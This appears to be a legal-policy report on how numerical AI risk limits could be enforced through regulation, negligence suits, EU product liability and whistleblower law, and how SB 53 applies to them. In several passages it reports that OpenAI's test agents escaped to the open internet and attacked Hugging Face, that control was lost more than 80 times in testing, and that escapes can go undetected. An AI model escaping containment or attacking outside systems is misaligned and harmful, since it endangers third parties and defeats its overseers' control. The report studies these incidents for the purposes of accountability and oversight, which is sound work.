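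The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Its later public action against OpenAI centered on other events. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The office announced a formal investigation and then a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued in November.

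On its cover, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If the case goes to trial, the state may again have to argue about what a company's documents required.

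### Would a state-written limit have settled it?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, this arrangement let OpenAI use the document announcing the release to explain what its own rule had meant.

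A rule written by the state would have removed that advantage. OpenAI's intended meaning would not have mattered, and the company could have asked the regulator for a ruling before release. OpenAI also couldn't have changed the rule, whereas SB 53 let it add the autonomy condition to its framework before releasing the model, as long as it published and justified the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

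But a rule can be unclear even if the state writes it. If a legislature had copied the same table into a statute, lawyers could still have argued over its two columns.

A limit on probability would have avoided the wording problem but moved the argument to the estimate. Suppose an internal disaster requires a model autonomous enough to act alone, and that, given such a model, the chance of everything else going wrong is 1 in 400 a year. If OpenAI put the chance of sufficient autonomy at 1 in 100, its estimate would be 1 in 40,000, well under a limit of 1 in 10,000. A critic who put it at 1 in 2 would get 1 in 800, more than twelve times the limit. These figures are invented, but nobody could show which estimate was right, because the estimate also depends on the missing autonomy test.

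A rule about missing evidence would have helped most. If the law had required developers to assume long-range autonomy until an approved test ruled it out, OpenAI's admission that it had no robust test would have decided the matter. A legislature could write that rule with or without a probability limit.

### How water law proves a violation

For about half a century, US water law has required factories and sewage plants to measure their discharges against fixed limits, with penalties for exceeding them. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a plant needs a permit to discharge pollutants through a pipe into a river. The permit usually sets numerical limits, such as a maximum concentration of mercury. The plant samples its own discharge and sends the results to the regulator in discharge monitoring reports, which the public can read. Liability is strict, so a result above the limit is a violation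 even if the operator was careful and the discharge caused no harm.

The Supreme Court's decision in Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000) illustrates how a fixed limit simplifies a case. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina with a daily average mercury limit of 1.3 parts per billion. The company exceeded the limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the environment but still imposed a penalty of $405,880. The Supreme Court held that the environmental groups could sue because their members had reasonable fears about using a nearby river, whether or not the river had been harmed.

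A polluter's own reports are usually the main evidence of a violation, and knowingly falsifying them is a crime. In a 1987 case against Union Oil, a federal appeals court refused to let the company escape liability by arguing that its samples had been wrong. Other courts have allowed this defense when the company had evidence of a specific laboratory error.

Laidlaw was a citizen suit, which people affected by a violation can bring under the Act when the government doesn't. They must give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation. If they win, the court can order the polluter to comply, to pay penalties to the US Treasury, and to cover the plaintiffs' legal costs.

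A single success rate for these suits means little, because many end in settlements, ranging from a full cleanup to a token payment, and published decisions leave most of those out. The decided cases are more useful for showing why plaintiffs win. When a company's own reports list results above a numerical limit, judges can often find it liable without a trial, and the parties argue about who may sue, whether the violations are continuing and how much the company should pay.

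In Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. The same restriction would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months, while a sewage plant runs for decades. If an AI law copied the water rules, a developer could withdraw a model during the 60-day notice period and leave the plaintiffs without a case.

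Outsiders have weaker legal options in California. They can't seek penalties under SB 53, but in November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's general unfair competition law. Under that law, private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties and can sue only if they have lost money or property. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on news stories about AI agents that attacked outside systems, including an Australian government healthcare database. A plaintiff in a water case would instead attach the company's own monitoring reports.

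SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, according to Public.Law's text of the statute. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries don't have to contain a number. The developer can redact the documents it publishes, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must keep the full versions for five years.

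A regulator that receives no routine reports depends on what it can extract from the developer. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported the suit before OpenAI had responded to his request for comment, so the allegation is one side's account. A duty to file reports would have made the state's argument simpler, because failing to file one is itself a violation.

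The Clean Water Act allows penalties of more than $60,000 a day for each violation, so exceeding one limit for a year could cost a company over $20 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. An AI law with a risk limit would have to specify whether a model that stays on sale for 100 days while above the limit counts as one violation or 100.

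### When the rule prescribes a result

Some water permits have set conditions on the quality of the receiving water as well as limits on the discharge. San Francisco's permit for a sewage plant on the Pacific prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of the ocean's water quality standards. The permit specified the result the city had to avoid, but not what it had to do to avoid it. In City and County of San Francisco v. EPA, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Clean Water Act doesn't authorize the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to impose such terms.

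Justice Alito wrote for the majority that working out what a discharger must do is the agency's job. Before 1972, regulators had to find polluted water and work backward to whoever was responsible. He argued that Congress had deliberately abandoned that approach. He also saw no fair way to apply a result-based term when several dischargers share the same water. The EPA can still require specific practices that don't involve a number. In dissent, Justice Barrett warned that barring result-based terms could make it harder for the agency to issue permits at all.

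A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of an AI catastrophe works more like the term that the Court struck down than like a limit on mercury, even though it contains a number. It sets the outcome and leaves the developer to work out which tests and safeguards will achieve it. If the limit covered the whole industry, regulators would also face the shared-river problem, since each developer could blame the others when the total risk exceeded the limit.

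The ruling interprets one statute, so it wouldn't prevent Congress or a state from passing an AI limit of this kind. The practical objections would remain, though they are weaker if the limit applies to an estimate made before release. San Francisco might learn that it had violated its permit only after someone tested the ocean water, but a developer would at least know its own estimate before deciding whether to release the model.

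The majority also worried about the permit shield. Under the Clean Water Act, a discharger that complies with its permit generally can't face a federal enforcement action or a citizen suit for violating the Act. A result-based term would defeat that protection, because a city could follow every specific instruction and still be liable for the state of the water. Courts have limited the shield to pollutants that the applicant disclosed or the regulator otherwise anticipated. In 2014 a coal company lost the protection because it hadn't disclosed selenium in its discharge.

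A similar shield for AI would make compliance much easier to judge. A developer that passed the required tests and installed the required safeguards would have obeyed the law, even if the regulator had chosen the wrong tests. The public would suffer any harm from that mistake. As the selenium rule suggests, one way to limit the harm is to withdraw protection from a developer that left a known way that a disaster could happen out of its submission. Whether a shield should also block claims for damages is a separate question.

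### A measured discharge and an inferred risk

Water regulators can derive a discharge limit from the condition they want in the river. Suppose the standard for a pollutant is 1 microgram per liter and the river carries nine liters of clean water for each liter that a factory discharges. The resulting ten liters can hold 10 micrograms, so the factory may discharge up to 10 micrograms per liter. Real permits need more complicated models, but the regulator can test the river later and tighten the permit if the river fails the standard.

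An AI regulator could try the same thing by working out which test scores and safeguards would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. Those requirements would be as easy to enforce as a mercury limit. But nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly to check the calculation, and the regulator would learn very little from years without a disaster. Water law therefore supports the claim that fixed limits make violations easier to prove, but only for things that a regulator can count or measure.

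Some AI incidents fit that description. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A regulator could set a maximum for such escapes and compare the count with it, much as the court did with Laidlaw's mercury results. But the count would include only the escapes that were detected. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A limit on reported escapes would reward a developer for looking less carefully, unless the law also required monitoring and punished developers who failed to do it.

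### Which AI violations would be clear

The clearest violations of an AI risk limit would be those a regulator could prove from the developer's records, without working out the true risk. The table is based on a hypothetical law that requires a risk estimate before release, specifies the method and statistic, and sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| What happened | What the regulator would have to prove | Is the violation clear? |
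|---|---|---|
| The developer released a model without making an estimate | The release date and the absence of a filing | Yes |
| The developer's final internal estimate was 1 in 1,000 | The document, its date and the decision to release | Yes |
| The developer skipped a required test | The list of required tests and the developer's test records | Yes, unless the law accepts "equivalent" tests |
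| The developer estimated 1 in 20,000, but an outside expert estimated 1 in 2,000 | That the developer departed from the required method | Usually not |
| The estimate left out a route to disaster | That a competent analyst would have included it | Only if the developer knew about it or the law listed it |
| A catastrophe followed an estimate of 1 in 20,000 | That the estimate was wrong when the developer made it | No, not from the event alone |

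The second row depends on the word "final". An employee might calculate a risk of 1 in 1,000 in an early draft. Colleagues might then correct a real error and get 1 in 20,000, or they might adjust the assumptions until the estimate met the limit. Staff would stop writing drafts if every draft above the limit counted as a violation, but a company could delete earlier drafts if only the signed version counted. A workable law would apply the limit to the signed estimate and require the developer to keep earlier versions, with a reason for each change. The regulator could then see that a safeguard's assumed failure rate had dropped from 1 in 10 to 1 in 25 the day before release, and ask what new evidence supported the change.

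## How breaking the limit would count in a lawsuit for damages

A regulator can penalize a company for exceeding a limit even if nobody gets hurt, as a court penalized Laidlaw over its mercury. A lawsuit for damages needs an injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) compares this to running a red light, where the driver may get a ticket without hurting anyone, but nobody can sue for negligence unless the driver injures someone. A developer that released a model at five times the permitted risk but harmed nobody would owe private claimants nothing. If people died, their families could use the broken limit in court, and how much it helped them would depend largely on how far the developer had exceeded it.

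### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty to be careful, didn't take reasonable care, and injured them as a result. Each point has to be more likely true than not. The injury also can't be too remote or unforeseeable a result of the carelessness.

The duty of care is usually easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never bought anything from it. But they expect states to disagree about whether a developer is liable when a criminal misuses its model, as states already do about gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

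Proving a lack of reasonable care is harder, because a jury normally decides what was reasonable and the AI industry has few settled practices to compare a company's conduct with. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used OpenAI's chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. To choose between those accounts, a jury would have to decide how much testing is enough.

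### When breaking a safety law settles the question

Under the rule of negligence per se, a court takes the standard of care from a safety law. A defendant who broke that law without an excuse counts as careless, and the jury doesn't consider whether a sensible company might have done the same. The claimant still has to show that the law was meant to protect people like them from this type of harm, and that breaking it caused the harm.

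The classic case is Martin v. Herzog, which New York's highest court decided in 1920. A car hit a buggy at night and killed its driver. His widow sued the motorist, who argued that the buggy lacked the lights required by statute. The trial judge let the jurors treat the missing lights only as evidence of negligence. The highest court held that breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself. But the missing lights counted against the dead man only if they had contributed to the crash, which they might not have done on a brightly lit street.

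The same court showed the limits of the rule in Brown v. Shyne (1926). A chiropractor had broken the law by practicing medicine without a license, and a woman he treated then became paralyzed. The court wouldn't let the jury infer from the violation that he had treated her carelessly. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, quote the court's requirement of a "logical connection" between the breach and the alleged negligence. A license would not have changed how he treated her, so she had to prove that the treatment itself was careless. New York's legislature later made unlicensed practice evidence of negligence in such cases.

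Releasing a model above an approved limit is like driving without lights, because the breach is itself the added danger. Some of the violations easiest for a regulator to prove are more like driving without a license. A developer that never estimated its model's risk would have broken the hypothetical law in the previous section. To win damages, a bereaved family would also have to show what a proper estimate would have found, and that the developer would then have added a safeguard or held the model back.

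Whether the other conditions are met depends on how lawmakers word the limit. If it expressly covers misuse, a developer can hardly call an attack with its model unforeseeable. Claimants could also use a general rule, cited by Ramakrishnan, that a crime doesn't excuse negligence when the chance of that crime is what made the conduct negligent. A limit on events that kill 1,000 or more people would give less help to the victims of an attack that killed 900. Their lawyers would argue that the attack caused the same type of harm on a slightly smaller scale, while the developer's lawyers would argue that lawmakers chose the number for a reason.

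The limit also has to bind the defendant. Hurwitz and Lu describe cases in which judges refused to let claimants use workplace safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. If an AI limit bound only developers, a claimant would probably struggle to use it against a bank that had used the model.

Courts accept some excuses for breaking a statute. In Tedla v. Ellman (1939), two people walked along a highway on the side that a statute forbade, because traffic on the other side was much heavier. New York's highest court held that this wasn't negligence as a matter of law, since obeying the statute would have been more dangerous. A developer might make the same argument if it kept a model running above the limit because hospitals were using it to fight off a cyberattack.

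### Specific rules and general duties

Courts apply negligence per se most readily to laws that require something definite. Hurwitz and Lu's examples include building codes and bans on serving alcohol to drunk customers. They contrast these with the federal requirement that employers provide a safe workplace. A jury that learns an employer had to keep its workplace "safe" must still decide what safety required.

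SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the same weakness, since a jury would have to decide what "foreseeable and material" means. A limit of 1 in 10,000 avoids this if it applies to the developer's own estimate, because the jury can compare the two numbers. If it applied to the true risk, a claimant would have the same difficulty as a regulator in proving that the developer had exceeded it.

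States also disagree about how much a breach proves. A Washington statute makes a breach only evidence of negligence in most cases. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty can be negligence in itself, but breaking an agency's regulation is only evidence of it. Breaking a limit enacted by the legislature would therefore be stronger proof of negligence in New York than breaking the same limit adopted by an agency, although agencies are better placed to revise limits.

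There are good reasons not to treat a breach as conclusive. Lawmakers who set a $1 million fine may not have meant to expose the offender to billions of dollars in damages. Some breaches are also trivial, and a jury that hears all the evidence can treat them that way.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, takes a middle course. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if it broke a statute, an ordinance or a public body's regulation, the breach caused death or injury, and the other conditions for negligence per se are met. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might have done. A developer that estimated its risk at 5 in 10,000 and released the model anyway would find that very hard to prove. If it had honestly estimated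 1 in 20,000 and later learned that the estimate was wrong, it would have a reasonable chance of rebutting the presumption.

### How courts have treated technical standards

Hurwitz and Lu studied how standards affect real lawsuits over technology. They searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that discuss standards in connection with liability, and kept the 107 cases where the standard mattered to the court's reasoning. The cases involved products such as ladders, forklifts, bicycle helmets and cars. They concluded that complying with a standard almost never settles a case, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself.

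Most of the standards in their sample weren't laws, so that finding need not contradict Martin v. Herzog. Their search terms include phrases such as "industry standard" and the names of bodies that write voluntary engineering standards, and a voluntary standard can't normally support negligence per se. In Saunders v. Consumers Energy (2022), a federal court in Michigan treated an industry code and the power company's internal standards only as evidence of carelessness, but the company's failure to comply with a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers supported a finding of negligence per se.

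The survey is therefore good evidence about what happens to voluntary AI standards in court, but weaker evidence about a limit with the force of law. Hurwitz and Lu say their sample isn't comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis, so they categorize the arguments but don't give success rates. The sample also omits the many cases that settled before a judge wrote anything. Another weakness is that Hurwitz and Lu used ChatGPT to find patterns in the cases and to draft parts of the article, which they then revised.

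Their most useful finding for an AI limit is that judges often deal with standards by deciding what an expert may tell the jury, for fear that jurors will treat an official-looking number as the answer to the whole case. A judge could let a family show that the developer exceeded the limit but exclude the family's expert's estimate of the true risk as unreliable. The defense could readily support a motion to exclude that estimate, since some of the people who build AI risk models advise against relying on those models' exact numbers. It would have more trouble excluding the developer's own estimate.

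Timing can also defeat a claim. In one of the surveyed cases, a court wouldn't accept a 1975 engineering standard as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. Courts have been more willing to admit a later standard to show that a safer design was possible. If a limit took effect in January and the disaster came from a model the developer had withdrawn in December, the family couldn't claim a breach. The family might still use the limit to show that lower risk was achievable, if other developers had met it with methods available in December.

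### Did the excess risk cause the disaster?

A developer that broke the limit has one strong defense left. It can argue that the disaster would have happened anyway, because the law permitted some risk and a model exactly at the limit could also have led to mass deaths.

Suppose the developer's final internal estimate of the risk was 5 in 10,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000, and an attacker used the model to kill 2,000 people. In 10,000 such years, we would expect about five such disasters, or about one if the developer had complied. So four of the five disasters, or 80%, would have happened only because of the breach. The claimant has to show a probability above 50% that the breach caused the deaths, so 80% is enough.

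If the estimated risk is 1.5 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, complying would have prevented only a third of the disasters. The developer has still broken the law, but the disaster would probably have happened anyway, so this way of proving causation fails. In general, if the risk is r and the limit is L, complying would have prevented a share (r − L)/r of the disasters, which is more than half only when the risk is more than twice the limit.

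| Estimated risk per year | Share above a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Is it more likely than not that the breach caused the disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 33% | No |
| 2 in 10,000 | 50% | No, exactly even |
| 2.5 in 10,000 | 60% | Yes |
| 5 in 10,000 | 80% | Yes |
| 10 in 10,000 | 90% | Yes |

Courts have used similar arithmetic for drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that families blaming the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show that it had more than doubled the risk. In AI cases, this approach would in effect double the approved limit for the purpose of damages. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, a developer whose system posed a risk of 1.9 in 10,000 would pay nothing, while one whose system posed a risk of 2.1 in 10,000 would pay for the whole disaster, because courts usually award full damages or none.

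These results depend on several assumptions, and lawyers would dispute each of them. One is that the risk estimate is correct. If the developer persuaded the jury that its own figure of 5 in 10,000 had been too cautious and the true risk was 1.9 in 10,000, the excess share would fall to 47%.

The claimant also has to show that the attacker used this model and needed it, because the estimate covers only the risk that the model added. Righetti put the existing chance of an epidemic started by a small group at 15 in 10,000 a year. The model would raise the total to 20 in 10,000, and compliance would have removed 4 of those 20. If people knew only that such an epidemic had happened, the chance that compliance would have prevented it would therefore be 20%. Logs of the attacker's conversations with the model could decide the case. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can keep such logs when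 it runs the model on its own servers, but usually can't once it has published the model for anyone to download.

The calculation also assumes that compliance would have reduced the risk of every kind of disaster in the same proportion. Suppose the risk of 5 in 10,000 consisted of 4.5 from biological attacks and 0.5 from cyberattacks. Suppose also that the developer would have complied by adding biological safeguards that cut the 4.5 to 0.5. If a biological attack then occurred, the probability that the breach caused it would be about 89%, but the breach would not have contributed to a cyberattack. Splitting the risk can also allow a claim over a small breach to succeed. If the total risk was 1.5 in 10,000, with 0.8 from biological attacks and 0.7 from cyberattacks, and new safeguards would have cut the biological part to 0.3, the probability that the breach caused a biological attack would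 be about 63%.

Finally, this reasoning holds only if the developer would have complied by reducing the risk exactly to the limit. If no available safeguard could have done that, the developer could have obeyed the law only by withholding the model. The disaster then wouldn't have happened unless the attacker could have used another company's model. On that view, even the developer whose model carried a risk of 1.5 in 10,000 caused the deaths. To avoid that conclusion, its lawyers would need to name a safeguard that would have brought the risk down to the limit, and the jury might then ask why the company hadn't installed it.

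Courts don't always require this arithmetic. Ramakrishnan discusses Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), in which doctors at a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She developed a fatal lung disease, and nobody could prove that the recommended dose would have been harmless to her. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that the overdose was wrongful because it raised the chance of such an injury, so when one followed, a court could find that the overdose had caused it. Exceeding an AI limit is wrongful for the same reason. A judge who followed Calabresi might let the jury decide even at 1.5 in 10,000, though other judges wouldn't have to.

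### What a fixed number would do to negligence law

Many legal scholars have argued that negligence is a poor fit for AI and that developers should face strict liability, which would make them pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability, with some changes. Negligence covers harms that specialized rules miss. Product liability, for example, applies to things that a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't cover models that escape from internal testing, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. Negligence also lets a court consider benefits that the developer doesn't capture, such as better defenses against hackers, whereas strict liability could discourage a release that does more good than harm.

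An approved limit would keep the wide coverage but remove much of the jury's weighing of risks against benefits, because lawmakers would have done it beforehand for all models at once. If the limit is badly set, that is a loss, because a jury hears about one model and one disaster in detail. Supporters of a limit want less weighing in court because a developer can prepare a sympathetic account of the benefits better than anyone else.

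A limit would also answer an objection to negligence claims from the law professor Gabriel Weil. He argues that when nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behavior, no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the developer can't be found negligent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can be careless. He makes a good case from drug law, where a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, but a court would still have to decide how dangerous a model must be before releasing it is negligent. A limit would settle that question, and the claimant could prove the breach without identifying a missing safeguard.

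Bankruptcy weakens all of these incentives. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer way. Under negligence it does, because extra care might persuade a jury that it wasn't at fault. A fixed limit strengthens this incentive for a developer that can get below it. For one that expects to stay far above it, the incentive largely disappears, because going from ten times the limit to five would cost money without changing the verdict.

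The most serious problem Ramakrishnan identifies is that liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks. A document showing that the developer knew of a danger can help prove causation and can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A numerical limit would make this problem worse if estimating the risk were optional. An internal memo that calls a risk "significant" is open to interpretation, but one that puts it at 5 in 10,000 would prove the breach and, by the arithmetic above, most of the causation, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company against writing it.

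Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer pay extra damages if it causes harm that it hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose, or if it causes harm and hadn't hired independent investigators. He doubts that changing liability alone would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks before anyone gets hurt. This strengthens the case for making risk estimates compulsory under a risk limit, since damages suits would otherwise punish developers that measured their risk and spare those that didn't.

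He also proposes a reform that would help some claimants even if there were no risk limit. It would let a jury find a developer negligent, without further evidence of carelessness, when its model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The reform would suit a case like the attack on Hugging Face. It would help less when a model had only given a skilled attacker good answers to harmless-looking questions. In that case the model wouldn't have obviously malfunctioned, and a breach of the limit might be the clearest sign that the developer had done anything wrong.

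### Could breaking a company's own framework count?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework. A claimant in California could therefore argue that a developer that breaks its framework has violated a statute, which is a condition of section 669. The claimant could add that the legislature was concerned with care, citing its finding, quoted by Ramakrishnan, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

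A court might accept the argument that breaking an SB 53 framework is negligence per se, but it has strong reasons to resist it. Negligence per se assumes that lawmakers have already decided what care requires, and here the company decided. In Saunders, the permit supported negligence per se because a public authority had set its terms, while the company's internal standards were only evidence. An SB 53 framework falls between the two, since a private company writes it and a statute makes it binding. If breaking it were negligence per se, a developer that made strict, specific promises would face more liability than a rival that had promised almost nothing, and lawyers would respond by making frameworks vaguer.

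SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so the family of a single victim would have difficulty relying on it. Brown v. Shyne would be an obstacle to claims based on late or missing paperwork, because publishing a change to the framework on time doesn't make a model safer.

A company's violation of its own framework would still be useful evidence. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts can treat a departure from a company's own safety practice as a sign of negligence when it increases the risk. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, an injured person could have shown a jury the row of OpenAI's table that called for safeguards against misalignment and asked why the company had gone without them. The jury could have found this persuasive without deciding whether OpenAI had violated SB 53. But OpenAI could have offered its own reading of the table and argued that it had acted reasonably. Negligence per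 se avoids that open-ended argument, and an approved limit would be a stronger candidate for it because a public authority would have chosen the number.

### The EU's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give European claimants a different route. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. American courts haven't decided whether AI is a product, although a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025, in a case that later settled.

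Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm in question. This resembles negligence per se, except that it concerns a defect in the product rather than carelessness by the company. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The disclosure rule could matter a great deal for AI, since a developer that refused an order to disclose its risk estimate would make the claimant's case easier.

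The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but the nearest American rule is stricter on this point. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law that courts may adopt or reject, says that breaking a product safety law makes the product defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. In a state that follows it, a developer whose model counted as a product couldn't argue that the model was safe enough anyway.

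European law makes causation easier for claimants to prove than the usual American rule does. Once a claimant proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. A family suing over a model at 1.5 times the limit would start with this presumption in its favor. The developer could try to rebut it by arguing that two-thirds of such disasters would have happened even with a compliant model. No court has yet decided whether that argument is enough. The directive also prevents the developer from reducing its liability merely because an attacker contributed to the harm.

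The AI Act sets no numerical limit on risk, but it requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a claimant could argue that this is a mandatory safety requirement. The company would reply that it had done both, and the court would have to decide how much reduction the Act required. If EU lawmakers added a limit on the risk from each model, a claimant could point to an estimate that a model exceeded it and invoke the presumption.

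## How a published limit could protect employees who report danger

A regulator or a bereaved family can use an internal estimate of 5 in 10,000 only if they know it exists. The company has little reason to tell them, so they may have to learn about it from an employee, who risks being fired. Whistleblower laws forbid this retaliation, but many protect only people who report illegal conduct. An employee who reports a serious risk that no law prohibits may have no protection.

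### The gap for lawful dangers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated. They also objected to confidentiality agreements that let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

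The letter asked companies, not legislators, for change. It called on them to stop forbidding criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI (AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

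OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline for staff since April 2024. The company's policy still bars current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. What they can safely tell a regulator about a model's risk therefore depends on which disclosures the law protects. California and the EU have extended protection to more disclosures since the letter, and US senators have proposed a federal law.

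### How a limit turns a danger into a violation

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or to a superior. In 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the legal think tank LawAI pointed out that a new law protecting only reports of violations would probably be redundant, but that protecting reports of danger would add to existing protections. An approved limit would make some dangers illegal, so the existing law would already cover an employee who reported them.

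Suppose California limits a developer's signed risk estimate to 1 in 10,000 a year. A security engineer at a San Francisco company finds the signed estimate for a model released last week in a shared folder. The estimate is 5 in 10,000.

To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. She has to compare the company's risk estimate with the published limit, and check that the estimate is the signed version and that the company has released the model. She doesn't have to prove that the true risk is 5 in 10,000, or that anyone is likely to die. If the company had replaced the estimate with a corrected one that she had no reason to know about, her report would be wrong, but she should still be protected.

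The signed estimate and the release date are her evidence. She could give the attorney general the estimate's file name and date without copying the file, and the state could then demand the document. That would lower the risk of a dispute over whether she had taken trade secrets.

An employee could report a danger to the attorney general, another government agency, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that neither the general whistleblower law nor SB 53 explicitly protects her if she goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

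If the company fired her, she could sue, but she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She could win damages and ask for a court order while the case continued. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, which is at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

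A published limit would make it easier for a fired employee to show that she had reported a violation, but it wouldn't help her show why she was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

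Her protection also depends on whether the law limits the mean estimate of the risk or the true risk. In the earlier example of an uncertain estimate, the mean was five times the limit, but there was only a 1 in 5 chance that the true risk was above it. If the law limits the mean, an engineer who sees that estimate has found a violation. If it limits the true risk, the company could argue that no reasonable person would infer a violation from a 1 in 5 chance.

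Unclear wording in a published limit would be less of a problem for an employee than for a regulator. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards, while an OpenAI employee reporting the same omission would only have needed a reasonable belief that it did. SB 53 already makes some otherwise lawful risks reportable as violations, because it requires a large developer to follow its own framework. But a developer can remove an employee's grounds for reporting a broken promise by deleting the promise from its framework, which it couldn't do with a limit set by the state.

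### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a second kind of protection, for employees who report a danger even though it may be legal. It applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and the theft of a model's weights if it leads to harm or loss of property. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and expects that a court may have to decide.

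The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, so the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs a model to carry out.

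Without an approved limit, the engineer would have to argue that she was a covered employee and that a chance of 5 in 10,000 was "material" and "substantial". The company could reply that there was a 99.95% chance of no such disaster that year. With a limit, she could use the general law without having to argue either point.

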